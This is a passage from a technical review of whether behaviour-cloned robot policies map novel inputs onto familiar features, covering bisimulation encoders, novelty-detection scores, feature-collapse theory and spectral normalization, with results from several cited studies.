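Small changes to the method removed its advantage. On the outdoor route with several intersections, training the encoder simply to name the correct direction reduced success to 16%, compared with NoMaD's 48%. With three directions instead of five, success fell to 2%, and with seven it was 50%. Every version that left out one of the three losses did worse than NoMaD. On the basic outdoor route, applying the losses throughout training instead of only at the start reduced success to 0%. Compressing features around the wrong description of the task can therefore produce a worse policy than leaving the encoder alone.

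### Tight clusters and novelty detection

None of these clustering experiments on robots measured novelty detection. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) found in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* that tighter clusters in image classifiers make novel images easier to detect but make the features less useful for learning new categories. They built networks whose features cluster loosely in the encoder and tightly in a later part, then compared the two parts.

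The detection threshold was set so that 95% of familiar images passed. In one network, 65% of novel images also passed when the score came from the tight features, compared with 88% for the loose ones. But a new classifier trained to recognize new categories had an error of 66% with the tight features and 42% with the loose ones. Two other architectures showed the same trade-off.

The likely reason is that tight clusters leave more empty space around them, where novel images can stand out. Discarding variation among familiar images therefore doesn't prevent the detection of unfamiliar ones, as long as those fall outside the clusters. The transfer results don't contradict Qi and colleagues, who tested each policy on the task it had learned, not on a new one.

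Two details limit what roboticists can take from this. The score came from the classifier's outputs rather than the density of its features. The relationship also did not hold in a small vision transformer, where the modified network detected novel images better than the ordinary one even though its clusters were slightly looser.

### Bisimulation: a definition of what a task needs

The argument for discarding information needs a definition of "what the task does not need". Bisimulation, a concept from the theory of decision processes, provides one. It groups situations that are interchangeable for the purposes of control. Two histories of observations and actions, $H$ and $H'$, may share a group only if, for every action $a$ and every group $G$,

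$$R(H,a) = R(H',a) \quad\text{and}\quad P(G\mid H,a) = P(G\mid H',a).$$

Histories in the same group must have the same distribution of rewards and the same chance of reaching each group next. An encoder can safely merge them, because any sequence of actions leads to the same distribution of rewards from each one.

This definition gives the right answer under both interpretations of the worked example. If $x_2$ is the colour of the table, the inputs (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 8) lead to the same results, so the encoder should group them. If $x_2$ measures an obstacle, moving by 0.5 reaches the target in one case and causes a collision in the other, so the encoder must keep them apart.

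In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder on this principle for robots that learn from rewards. Their method, VIBES, trains the features to predict rewards and the next features. A second network predicts the next features from the full history. If it does better, the encoder has lost something useful, and the loss pushes the encoder to keep it. An encoder that kept everything would also satisfy this loss, so VIBES makes the encoder discard information by limiting how much the features can hold.

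Freed and colleagues tested VIBES on six simulated tasks with background videos, changing colours and a moving camera. It achieved an average return of 701, compared with 599 for the best competing method and 417 for the same network trained to reconstruct images.

In a task where an arm lifts a cube in front of one of 88 indoor scenes, only 8.0% of an image's nearest neighbours in VIBES's feature space showed the same scene. The figure would be about 1.1% by chance, and it was 40.9% for DreamerV3, a method that learns to reconstruct its images. VIBES had largely discarded the background, as its designers intended.

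VIBES discarded the background but did not outperform DreamerV3. It scored 562 on lifting the cube and 757 on turning a tap, while DreamerV3 scored 607 and 851. The differences were not statistically significant, and DreamerV3 had about three times as many learned parameters. A sufficiently large network may be able to keep irrelevant information with little loss in task performance.

*JEPA-Bisim* (2026) applies the idea to features from pretrained networks such as DINOv2 by adding a bisimulation encoder. The method does not need to predict rewards. Its features have a tenth as many dimensions as those of an earlier planning system, and its plans still work when the background changes or distracting objects move through the scene.

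Freed and colleagues acknowledge that information discarded for one task may be essential for another, so their encoder has to be retrained when the reward changes. Their proof that the best possible encoder respects bisimulation assumes training data that covers every history and action. A robot that learns from rewards might roughly meet this condition by colliding with things during training. Behaviour cloning uses no rewards, and its demonstrations usually contain no collisions.

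### Harmless changes and unseen dangers

The main objection to discarding is that the action loss does not show what the task can do without. In the worked example, an encoder that discards the table colour has the same loss whether or not it also discards an obstacle absent from the demonstrations.

Every method that discarded the right information relied on something beyond the expert's actions. Majumdar varied the colours in a known order, Qi and colleagues supplied object positions, Son and colleagues chose the directions and their order, and Freed and colleagues used rewards. These additions work for variation that an engineer has anticipated, but they offer no protection against variation that nobody expected, such as a stray cable on the table.

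The benefit of keeping information about the obstacle comes entirely from the alarm, and the information does not make the policy itself safe. With $v = 0.3$, the policy based on $g$ moves by 1.7, which is no more likely to avoid the obstacle than moving by 0.5.

| What $x_2$ represents | Encoder discards $x_2$ | Encoder keeps $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Table colour | correct move, no alarm | possibly wrong move, false alarm |
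| Obstacle | collision, no alarm | unpredictable move, correct alarm |

An engineer can avoid the wrong moves by letting the policy discard $x_2$ and giving the monitor its own features. The remaining question is whether the false alarms are worth it. Suppose a fraction $q$ of novel scenes are dangerous, a false alarm costs $A$, and an accident costs $C$ more than a correct alarm. If the monitor flags every novel scene, it is worth having when

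$$qC > (1-q)A, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{A}{A+C}.$$

If an accident is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor is worth using once about 1% of novel scenes are dangerous. Accidents may be minor enough for a robot that handles crisps to favour a policy that ignores most changes, but if a robot works beside people, even rare dangers can justify many unnecessary stops. The engineer has to estimate $q$ from experience of where the robot will work, because the demonstrations contain no novel scenes.

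## Whether trained robot policies map novel inputs onto familiar features

A second network, or a constraint on the first, is more useful the more often trained policies discard input changes that matter. The worked example shows only that behaviour cloning allows them to do so, and the evidence from real policies is much more limited than the theory.

### What would demonstrate collapse

To demonstrate harmful collapse, an experiment must show that the features of novel inputs lie among the training features, that the policy fails on those same inputs, and that another score, computed from the same observations but not from the policy's features, detects them.

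If the policy succeeds, it may be ignoring a nuisance variation, as it should when the table changes colour. If no other score detects the inputs, the observations may contain no sign of novelty, for example because the obstacle was outside the camera's view. In the worked example, encoder $f$ meets all three conditions when $x_2$ is an obstacle, since any score computed directly from $x_2$ detects the input.

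Researchers more often report only that a density score missed many failures, which can have causes other than feature collapse, such as a threshold set too high. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a VLA called X-VLA to stack small wooden blocks and scored each run by the Mahalanobis distance of its features from the training features. At their threshold, the score caught only 7% of the failures. But it ranked the runs well, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.83, where 1 is perfect and random ranking would give about 0.54, the share of runs that failed. They had calibrated the threshold on 20 successful runs with a 5% limit on false alarms. With those numbers, the conformal formula sets the threshold at the highest of the 20 scores, so one unusual run can put it above the scores of most failures.

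The score may also summarize the features badly. X-VLA plans 30 actions at a time and computes a separate feature vector for each. On a toy kitchen task, a score with a separate mean and covariance for each of the 30 positions ranked every failure above every success, for an area of 1.00. When Seligmann and colleagues pooled the positions into one mean and covariance, the area fell to 0.67. Both scores used the same features, so an engineer who had tried only the pooled version might have blamed the encoder.

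Finally, many failures do not involve novel inputs. A robot can drop a block in a scene just like its demonstrations, and a good density score should stay low in that case.

A more direct test would be to train a classifier to tell the features of novel images from those of familiar ones. If it failed even with plenty of labelled examples, the encoder would probably have discarded the differences between the two groups. If it succeeded, the features would still contain that information, and the engineer could look for a better novelty score.

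### Collapse over steering commands

The most complete robot example of collapse is in a dynamics model, not a policy encoder. Yu and colleagues trained the model on collision-free drives around an obstacle and found that it responded too weakly to steering near the obstacle (see the first section). The model collapsed the effects of different commands in the same scene, rather than the appearance of different scenes.

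The simulated vehicle moves at a constant 1 metre per second, and the obstacle is a disc with a radius of 0.4 metres. The model encodes each overhead image and uses the steering command to predict the encoding of the next one. Its training drives used expert and random steering. They included many images from close to the obstacle but little variety in steering there, so a count of training images would have made this region seem well covered.

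To measure how the model responds to a change in command, the researchers held the scene fixed, altered the command and recorded how far the predicted encoding of the next image moved. They then computed the true next image for each altered command, passed it through the same encoder and recorded how far its encoding moved. The same change in steering turns the vehicle by the same amount everywhere, but near the obstacle the predicted encoding moved much less than the true image's encoding, even for small changes in the command.

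The encodings of the true images moved apart, so the encoder distinguished outcomes that the dynamics model merged during prediction. The experiment gives no sign that the encoder had collapsed these images.

Yu and colleagues tested two other novelty scores besides the nearest-neighbour distance, which missed the altered commands on average. One was the disagreement among ten networks trained to imitate the dynamics model. This disagreement sometimes fell as the commands became stranger, probably because all ten networks had learned the same weak response. The other score used flow matching, which trains a network to transform familiar predictions into standard normal noise and scores a new prediction by how far from zero it ends up. This score responded most strongly to the altered commands, though some dangerous ones still scored low enough to be accepted.

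This case therefore nearly meets the conditions for harmful collapse, although it involves predictions rather than features. Novel commands produced familiar-looking predictions that were badly wrong, and a different score detected some of what the nearest-neighbour distance missed.

### When a missed error is certain

Yu and colleagues' Proposition 1 is the exact form of the failure condition described in the first section. Let $d$ be the distance between a new command and a demonstrated one. Within a radius $r$ of the demonstrated command, the true outcome moves by at least $m$ per unit of $d$ and the prediction by at most $L_F$, which is smaller than $m$. The model's error at the demonstrated command is $\varepsilon_0$. The score there lies a margin $\gamma$ below the threshold and rises by at most $K$ per unit of movement in the prediction. The monitor then accepts every command with

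$$\frac{E+\varepsilon_0}{m-L_F} \;<\; d \;\le\; \min\left\{r,\; \frac{\gamma}{K L_F}\right\},$$

even though the prediction error exceeds $E$.

The left side comes from the minimum growth of the error and the right side from the maximum growth of the score.

This example uses $m = 1$, $\varepsilon_0 = 0.05$, $E = 0.4$, $\gamma = 0.2$, $K = 1$ and $r = 2$. The value $K = 1$ is realistic because a nearest-neighbour distance can never increase by more than the prediction moves.

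| Model's response $L_F$ | Error must exceed 0.4 beyond | Score cannot trigger the alarm up to | Certain misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 to 2.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.64 to 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 2.25 | 0.25 | none |

With $L_F = 0.1$, the monitor accepts every command that deviates by more than 0.5 and at most 2. At a deviation of 1, the prediction is off by at least 0.85, but the score has used at most half of its margin. With $L_F = 0.8$, no deviation satisfies both bounds. The range of guaranteed misses disappears once $L_F$ reaches about 0.31, so in this example a model with less than a third of the true response can fall outside the proposition.

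Commands outside the range of certain misses may still go undetected, because $L_F$ is only an upper limit on the model's response and a particular command may move the prediction too little to trigger an alarm. The proposition also implies that a smaller error at the demonstrated command widens this range, so good test accuracy on familiar data offers no reassurance about detection.

A score that takes the command as a direct input, as the flow-matching score does, can also respond to changes in the command itself. If such a score can rise by up to $K_u$ per unit of change in the command, the right-hand limit becomes $\gamma/(K_u + K L_F)$. With $L_F = 0.1$ and $K_u = 0.4$, this limit is 0.4, below the 0.5 where the misses would begin, so the proposition no longer guarantees any misses. This may partly explain why flow matching did better.

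The same reasoning applies to an encoder if $d$ measures a change in the scene instead of a change in the command. Encoder $f$ in the worked example has $L_F = 0$ for changes in $x_2$, so the score never rises and every such change is certain to be missed. Finding out whether a trained policy encoder responds as weakly to obstacles requires measurement, and Yu and colleagues' method of comparing responses could be adapted for this.

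### Training the model to respond

Their remedy adds a penalty to the training loss when the prediction responds too weakly to the command:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(g - \left\lVert \frac{\partial F(z,u)}{\partial u} \right\rVert_F^2\right)_+\right].$$

Here $F(z,u)$ is the prediction from state $z$ and command $u$. The squared norm adds up how strongly each number in the prediction responds to each number in the command. The subscript $+$ turns negative values into 0, so the penalty is 0 whenever the response is at or above the target $g$.

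The penalty applies only where the training data is dense. Every 10,000 training steps, the program ranks the training examples by the distance from their predictions to those of their nearest neighbours and keeps the closest 20% or 30%. Where the data is sparse, it gives little evidence of the correct response, and forcing a response could amplify errors. Even in dense regions, the penalty forces a response without specifying the right one, so it can make a strange command stand out without making its prediction accurate.

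Yu and colleagues tested the effect on planning with a controller that proposed random commands and a filter that used the novelty score to replace suspicious commands with less suspicious ones. They ran 200 trials with the simulated vehicle and 50 with a four-legged robot that had learned from an hour of collision-free driving. The table shows the share of safe runs.

| Robot | Novelty score | Ordinary model | Model with penalty |
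|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated vehicle | nearest neighbours | 60% | 80% |
| Simulated vehicle | flow matching | 91% | 96% |
| Simulated vehicle | ensemble | 38% | 44% |
| Four-legged robot | nearest neighbours | 24% | 38% |
| Four-legged robot | flow matching | 90% | 100% |
| Four-legged robot | ensemble | 15% | 75% |

The penalty helped in every row, but the choice of score often mattered more. For both robots, flow matching on the ordinary model beat nearest neighbours on the improved one. On the four-legged robot, the nearest-neighbour filter replaced fewer than 5% of commands with either model. Yu and colleagues suggest that real scenes vary too much for distances to a limited set of examples to work well. If so, the nearest-neighbour score would perform poorly even with a fully responsive model.

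In a third task, a simulated arm pulled the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. With the same imperfect policy throughout, the failure rate was 24.3% without a filter, 19.6% with a filter built on the ordinary model and 15.0% with one built on the improved model. When Yu and colleagues also trained the policy inside each model, the failure rate was 11.8% with the ordinary model and 4.7% with the improved one. Completed runs rose only from 86.9% to 90.0%, because part of the drop in failures came from runs that did not finish, which rose from 1.3% to 5.3%.

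More sensitivity sometimes made results worse. Raising the target $g$ from 8 to 12 in the block task increased the failure rate to 12.8%, slightly above the ordinary model's. With the nearest-neighbour score, applying the penalty to all the training data instead of only the dense regions reduced the simulated vehicle's safe runs from 80% to 69.5%.

A rival method adds a network that must recover each demonstrated command from the states before and after it. With nearest neighbours, two versions kept the vehicle safe in 62% and 49.5% of runs, compared with 60% for the ordinary model. Keeping information about the training data may not be enough, because a model can encode which demonstrated command occurred and still respond weakly to commands that nobody demonstrated. Auxiliary objectives for policy encoders share this weakness.

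The penalty would be harder to apply to a policy encoder, because a camera image contains many thousands of numbers, while a steering command is only one. The norm adds up the response over all the numbers in the image, so an encoder could reach the target by responding to the lighting and still ignore a cable.

### VLAs whose features reveal failure

Yu and colleagues showed that a robot's learned model can make novel inputs look familiar, but Seligmann and colleagues found that policy features often distinguish novel inputs from familiar ones. They fine-tuned X-VLA and a larger VLA, $\pi_{0.5}$, on six real tasks with 100 demonstrations each, then ran each policy in familiar and altered scenes. The alterations included new block colours, extra objects, cups of different sizes and a toy kitchen in a different place. None of these policies had a distance-preserving constraint or an auxiliary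 objective meant to help a monitor.

The score uses the features just before the final linear layer that produces the actions. If collapse were complete, it should be most obvious there, because those features need to encode little beyond the action.

Both VLAs use flow matching to refine random noise step by step into an action, so the features depend on the noise as well as on the observation. To remove this variation, Seligmann and colleagues draw one noise vector, keep it fixed, and always compute the features at the first refinement step. The score is the largest squared Mahalanobis distance among the positions in the plan, so a single unusual position can trigger an alarm.

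The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking gets an area about equal to the share of failed runs, so each area is meaningful only when compared with that share.

| Task | X-VLA: failed runs | X-VLA: area | $\pi_{0.5}$: failed runs | $\pi_{0.5}$: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Put cubes in a drawer | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
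| Nest cups | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Toy kitchen | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Stack T-shaped objects | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Load a toy mixer | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.77 |

The score beat random ranking in all twelve cases, by a wide margin in most. It also beat random ranking in simulation, on a benchmark that perturbs standard tasks, with an average area of 0.87 for X-VLA and 0.64 for $\pi_{0.5}$. Only 10% to 23% of $\pi_{0.5}$'s runs failed on this benchmark. The score could not have produced these results if the features had collapsed completely.

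The feature score is weakest for $\pi_{0.5}$ in the toy kitchen, with an area of 0.62 against 0.53 for guessing. A second score, which checks whether consecutive plans agree, reached 0.99 on the same runs. Collapse would produce this pattern, in which the policy fails and its features look familiar, but another score detects the problem. However, even with the same runs and network weights, the feature score varied greatly with the choice of noise vector, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.82. At least some of the weakness therefore came from how Seligmann and colleagues extracted the features.

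Noise can hide novelty in other scores too. They trained a random-network-distillation detector, like one of the baselines for InFeR, on $\pi_{0.5}$'s features. Its average area was 0.73 with the fixed noise vector but only 0.49 with random noise and features from every refinement step. On block stacking, the density score of Xu and colleagues reached 0.88, while the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.73 on the same features. An engineer who gets a weak result with one score therefore has good reason to try another before retraining the encoder.

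Seligmann and colleagues also show failures in which the features stayed close to the training data but the plans kept contradicting one another. These are the best candidates for collapse in a real policy, but they don't establish it, because a robot that switches back and forth between two reasonable plans can have familiar features at every moment even though the sequence is abnormal. Showing collapse would require confirming that the observations at those moments were novel, for example with a score from a separate network.

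Despite the strong results, the score may be unable to detect an unfamiliar object before the robot reaches it. It may instead detect the arm's drift, because a run that goes wrong often takes the arm to places that no demonstration visited, and behaviour cloning favours features that encode the positions of grippers and objects. The reported areas combine all the alterations with ordinary failures in familiar scenes, so they do not show whether a change of colour was harder to detect than a change of position.

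### A policy's encoder compared with pretrained ones

The thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* directly compares the same density score on the policy's features and on those of a separate network, in experiments on a monitoring system called Sentinel. Two simulated robots had to close a box with three lids, using a policy trained on 50 demonstrations. The tests used boxes with familiar sizes and proportions, as well as boxes stretched or shrunk beyond any in the demonstrations. The policy succeeded in 91% of runs with familiar boxes and 41% with unfamiliar ones.

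The score was the Mahalanobis distance to the features of 50 successful runs, added up over the course of each run. The features came from either the policy's own encoder or one of two pretrained image networks, CLIP and ResNet-18.

| Encoder | Familiar boxes: failures caught | Familiar boxes: successes passed | Unfamiliar boxes: failures caught | Unfamiliar boxes: successes passed | Unfamiliar boxes: average time to alarm |
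|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own | 25% | 98% | 100% | 0% | 1.6 s |
| CLIP | 100% | 95% | 100% | 0% | 8.2 s |
| ResNet-18 | 100% | 95% | 100% | 0% | 15.5 s |

With unfamiliar boxes, the policy's encoder set off the alarm in every run, much sooner than the pretrained networks did. Within about 1.6 seconds, the total exceeded what 95% of the calibration runs had accumulated by their end, so the encoder must have mapped these boxes very far from the familiar features instead of collapsing them together. The policy still closed 41% of the boxes, and all of those successes triggered false alarms. A monitor that compared the policy's successive plans did far better, catching 99% of the failures and passing 93% of the successes.

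The low figure for familiar boxes looks more like collapse, since the pretrained networks detected failures that the policy's encoder missed. But these boxes were not novel, and only about 9% of the runs failed, so the 25% figure is based on few cases. The score also accumulates over time, so a failed run that continues to the 24-second limit can score higher than a successful one that ends early, even if no single image looks unusual. CLIP and ResNet-18 took about 16 and 18 seconds on average to flag these failures, which would be consistent with run length partly causing the alarms. Seligmann and colleagues avoided this problem by letting every run continue to the time limit, even if the robot had already finished.

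The inputs also differed. The policy's encoder received point clouds, which record surface positions in three dimensions, while the pretrained networks received ordinary images. The researchers chose point clouds because a 5% change in an object's size may be hard to notice in an image. Size also affects where the robots must reach, so the action loss favours features that represent it. The comparison shows that a behaviour-cloned encoder can respond strongly to a novel scene when the change is relevant to the action, but it does not show how the encoder responds to an object that had no effect on any demonstrated action.

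### Training in a single domain

*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) argues from theory that a classifier loses information about its domain when all its training images come from a single domain. For example, a network trained to distinguish tissue types in microscope images does not need to represent that they are microscope images, so it may assign a photograph of a house number to one of the tissue types.

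Their proof divides an image into $x_y$, which determines its class, and $x_d$, which identifies its domain, and assumes that the two are independent. The network's features $z$ minimize

$$I(x_d, x_y; z) - \beta\, I(z; y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, $y$ is the class label and $\beta$ sets the balance. This is the information bottleneck, the same trade-off that InFeR's loss approximates. Because $x_d$ and $x_y$ are independent, the first term is at least $I(x_d;z) + I(x_y;z)$. Within a single domain, $x_d$ does not help to predict the label. Keeping information about it therefore raises the first term without improving the second, and the best features have $I(x_d;z) = 0$.

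The loss that Yang and colleagues call inevitable is inevitable only for a network that fully minimizes the first term. Ordinary classification and behaviour cloning have no such term. Networks trained with them may still compress to some extent, as Yang and colleagues argue most networks do, but how much they compress has to be measured.

Zero information also does not imply collapse. In the worked example, $x_2$ is the same in every demonstration, so $I(x_2;z)$ is 0 for any encoder, including $f$ and $g$. Yet only $g$ detects the novel input. If the information is an average over the training images, a value of zero does not determine where the encoder maps images from outside the demonstrations.

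*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) makes a similar argument without starting from the information bottleneck. It observes that the usual classification loss provides no gradient to preserve features that identify the domain. It predicts severe collapse on single-domain datasets but not on varied ones such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The missing gradient explains why a network might lose these features, but something else, such as weight decay, has to remove them. If the prediction is right, the evidence for distance-preserving encoders may understate how badly an unconstrained network does on narrow data, because most of that evidence comes from tests on CIFAR-10.

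To test their theory, Yang and colleagues trained classifiers on 11 narrow datasets, including satellite images, playing cards and diseased leaves, leaving out a third of the classes from each. They then measured how many novel images, drawn from the omitted classes and from other domains, passed as familiar at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. The table gives averages over ten of the datasets.

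| Network | Score | Other domains: share passed | Omitted classes: share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, pretrained only | nearest neighbours | 0.9% | 79.7% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | nearest neighbours | 25.4% | 61.9% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis | 18.5% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | classifier's confidence | 38.9% | 61.8% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis | 16.2% | 59.9% |

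The first two rows are the best evidence because they compare the same architecture before and after fine-tuning, using the same kind of score. Narrow training let about 28 times as many images from other domains pass, but made omitted classes easier to detect. Engineers fine-tune VLAs in a similar way, on demonstrations of a few tasks. The overlapping clusters of household objects in OpenVLA's features may be a related symptom.

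But the collapse was far from complete. Mahalanobis distance on the fine-tuned ResNet's features still separated other domains from the training domain with a score of 0.944, where 0.5 is chance. The classifier's confidence missed more than twice as many images from other domains as this distance did, so the features contained information that the confidence did not reflect. The results also varied widely with the training domain. Mahalanobis distance missed 3.8% of images from other domains after training on kidney tissue but 52.1% after training on food.

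The abstract's headline figure of 53% is also wrong for handwritten digits. When the classifier had learned from medical images, 38.2% of digits passed when scored by the classifier's confidence, and 27.7% when scored by Mahalanobis distance. The 53% is the average over eight sets of novel images, scored by confidence.

Yang and colleagues used Fano's inequality to infer a minimum for the information in the features from how well the scores worked, and they acknowledge that they did not measure the information itself. Suppose a detector has to tell two equally common domains apart. If it is wrong 5% of the time, the features must contain at least 0.71 bits about the domain, out of a possible 1. If it is wrong 30% of the time, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.12 bits, but the features could still contain the full bit if the detector uses it badly, so poor detection doesn't prove that the features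 have lost information.

### Whether the theory fits one laboratory's robot data

Demonstrations from a single laboratory seem to fit the first assumption well. The bench, cameras and lighting may barely change over hundreds of recordings, much like the background in a set of microscope images. A policy already trained on data from many laboratories starts with broader features, but so did the networks that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned.

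The assumption of independence fits less well. Wall colour may be irrelevant to the correct action, but camera position is relevant because the encoder has to relate the gripper's place in the image to its place in the room. Moving the camera changes that relation, so features that represent the gripper will probably shift too, which makes the theory less plausible for camera position than for wall colour.

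Full compression is also less likely in a robot policy than in a classifier. A label that distinguishes nine types of tissue carries at most 3.2 bits, while a plan for 20 or 30 movements in several dimensions can carry far more. The policy's features therefore have to retain more of the scene, and may also retain some irrelevant detail. Majumdar's detector, for example, detected the change in table colour from the features of an ordinary behaviour-cloned policy.

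The assumption that images from another domain have no valid label fits robot policies worst. A tissue classifier has no correct answer for a picture of a house number, so it should reject every image from outside its domain. A robot moved to another laboratory usually still has a correct action, which may be the same as before. In all the altered scenes that Seligmann and colleagues built, the robot could still complete its task. Losing the information that the laboratory has changed is harmful only if the new scene requires a different action or the policy fails there for another reason.

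## Whether spectral normalization preserves distances that matter in camera images

If a policy encoder maps scenes with important differences to similar features, spectral normalization is one of the less compute-intensive remedies. For a policy that uses camera images, it works only if the constraint preserves distances between images and those distances reflect changes an operator would want to know about.

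### Why an image encoder must merge some images

Smith and colleagues used a theorem that Brouwer proved in 1911 to show that no encoder with fewer outputs than inputs can be bi-Lipschitz. A bi-Lipschitz encoder is continuous and never maps two different images to the same output, and Brouwer's theorem rules out any such map to a space with fewer dimensions.

They also describe how to find images that collapse. Take an encoder that turns a 224-by-224 colour image (150,528 numbers) into 512 features. Near any given image, a matrix with 512 rows and 150,528 columns determines how small pixel changes affect the features, so at most 512 independent directions of change can affect them. The other 150,016, or 99.7%, have almost no effect if the step is small enough. Many tiny steps, each in a direction that has no effect at that point, could therefore lead to a distant image with nearly the same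 features. Changing $x_2$ under encoder $f$ in the worked example is a walk of this kind.

The theorem covers every possible grid of pixel values, and most such grids look like static. Images of a robot's workspace depend on far fewer quantities than the number of pixels, such as the positions of the arm, the objects and the lamps. An encoder with 512 features could in principle preserve distances among those images, so the practical question is which patterns a real network merges.

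### What downsampling merges

Convolutional networks reduce an image's resolution in several stages. Smith and colleagues point out that the usual methods all amount to an operation at full resolution followed by decimation, such as keeping only every second pixel.

A row of eight pixels with fine stripes (1, −1, 1, −1 and so on) is a distance of 4 from a uniform row in which every pixel is 1. If decimation keeps only the first pixel of each pair, both rows become 1, 1, 1, 1, an effect called aliasing. Averaging neighbouring pixels before decimation keeps these two rows distinct, because the stripes become 0 and the uniform row stays at 1. But the striped row now matches a uniform row of zeros, so blurring changes which patterns merge without changing how many do.

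Keeping only every $D$th pixel preserves patterns with periods longer than $2D$ pixels. ResNet-18, a common image encoder, halves the resolution five times, from 224 pixels to 7, so $D$ is 32 and only patterns with periods longer than 64 pixels are sure to survive. A thin cable on a table consists mostly of finer detail, which may be lost.

Finer detail can still survive downsampling if the network encodes it in its channels. The first layer of ResNet-18 computes 64 channels at half resolution, or 802,816 numbers, which is more than the image contains. A channel that responds to thin lines can record that a line is present, even at low resolution. Whether it responds to a cable depends on what the network learned.

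### What the frequency analysis guarantees

Smith and colleagues then proved a weaker guarantee, which covers only the coarse content of images. Let $H_u$ be a filter that removes all patterns finer than a cutoff $u$, and let $f(x) = x + g(x)$ be a residual layer whose learned part $g$ stretches distances by at most $L$, with $L$ below 1. Under certain conditions,

$$(1-L)\,\lVert H_u(x)-H_u(y)\rVert \;\le\; \lVert H_u(f(x))-H_u(f(y))\rVert.$$

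This applies the lower half of the residual bound to blurred images. Decimation leaves coarse patterns intact, so the guarantee can still hold after the resolution is reduced.

The main condition is that the difference between the two images must be strongest at low frequencies. Convolutions rescale each frequency separately, but ReLU mixes them, so if the fine detail were stronger, it could cancel the coarse part of the difference. The condition also has to hold at each layer before the resolution falls, and Smith and colleagues could not prove that it does. In their tests, low frequencies dominated in 66% of CIFAR-10 photographs, but the share dropped to about a fifth in some layers.

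On CIFAR-10, the learned part of each layer shrank coarse distances for every pair of images tested, so it could not cancel the shortcut. This was true with a spectral normalization cap of 0.9, with a cap of 9 and with no cap, so the constraint was not what preserved coarse distances in these photographs. It mattered more for handwritten digits. At the first block, the learned part shrank coarse distances for every pair with caps below 1, compared with 69% of pairs at a cap of 3 and 60% without a cap.

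A search for images whose features collapse gave less encouraging results. The search moved each CIFAR-10 photograph 4.47 units while trying to keep its features fixed. The features moved by about 0.9 with spectral norm caps below 1, by 0.75 with a cap of 3 and by 0.67 without a cap, so the constraint made collapse slightly harder to find. When the search changed only coarse patterns, the features moved even less, by 0.55 with a cap of 3, although the theory suggests they should move more. Adding a blurring filter after every residual layer protected coarse patterns but greatly reduced accuracy.

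The guarantee also applies only up to the last grid of features. ResNet-18 produces a final 7-by-7 grid in each of 512 channels and then averages each grid into a single number, so two scenes whose grids differ only in where something appears can have the same averages.

### Why engineers set the cap above 1

Too strict a cap can harm generalization, as Liu and colleagues warned. Smith and colleagues also found training difficult when they capped batch normalization below 1, so they moved the normalization out of the learned branch. Earlier methods typically used caps between 3 and 6, and the current *probly* library sets the cap for SNGP at 6.

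Any cap of 1 or more permits complete collapse. A layer could learn $g(x) = -x$, which multiplies distances by exactly 1, and its output $x + g(x)$ would be 0 for every image. Training is unlikely to produce this exact function.

*Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) still assumes that spectral normalization makes its network bi-Lipschitz for all inputs. It also offers the alternative of appending the raw input to the features, which does guarantee a lower bound because two inputs stay at least as far apart in feature space as they were originally. For the camera encoder above, this would mean 151,040 features, nearly all of them raw pixels, so a monitor would benefit only if pixel distance is a good measure of novelty.

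### A lighting change and a cable

Suppose each of the 150,528 numbers in the camera image lies between 0 and 1. Someone turns on a lamp, and every number rises by 0.05. The image has moved by

$$0.05 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 19.4.$$

Now suppose the lighting stays the same, but a cable 2 pixels wide and 96 pixels long appears in the gripper's path. It covers 192 pixels, or 576 numbers, and changes each by 0.5. The image has moved by

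$$0.5 \times \sqrt{576} = 12.$$

The harmless change is 1.6 times as large as the dangerous one. In general, if an obstacle covers a fraction $p$ of the image and changes those pixels by $h$, a uniform lighting change of more than $h\sqrt{p}$ alters the image more, in Euclidean distance, than the obstacle does. For the cable, this threshold is about 0.03, or 3% of the brightness range.

Preserving only coarse patterns makes the comparison worse. A simple stand-in for the filter $H_u$ replaces every 32-by-32 block of pixels with its average. The lighting change is the same everywhere, so its distance stays at 19.4. If the cable runs through three blocks and covers 64 of the 1,024 pixels in each, it changes each block's average by only 0.031, and its distance falls from 12 to 3.

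Both the constraint and the score can change these proportions. Even with a strict cap of 0.1, ten layers can stretch some differences about seven times as much as others, which is enough to reverse the original order. But the action loss does not train the network to stretch the difference a cable makes if no demonstration contained one. A Mahalanobis score gives less weight to lighting only if the lighting varied in the demonstrations.

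### How the methods fared under realistic shifts

In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022), Postels, Segu and colleagues tested several of these methods on changes closer to those a robot might meet. They measured how well each uncertainty score separated a network's correct predictions from its mistakes, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This differs from novelty detection because a good score should stay low on a strange image that the network still handles correctly.

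The first task was to classify CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five strengths. In the second and third, the network labelled every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The second used real streets with the same kinds of corruption. The third used a driving simulator, where the network trained on midday scenes and was tested on scenes with the sun below the horizon or with rain.

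| Method | Corrupted photographs | Corrupted streets | Simulated dusk and rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network's confidence | 0.782 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
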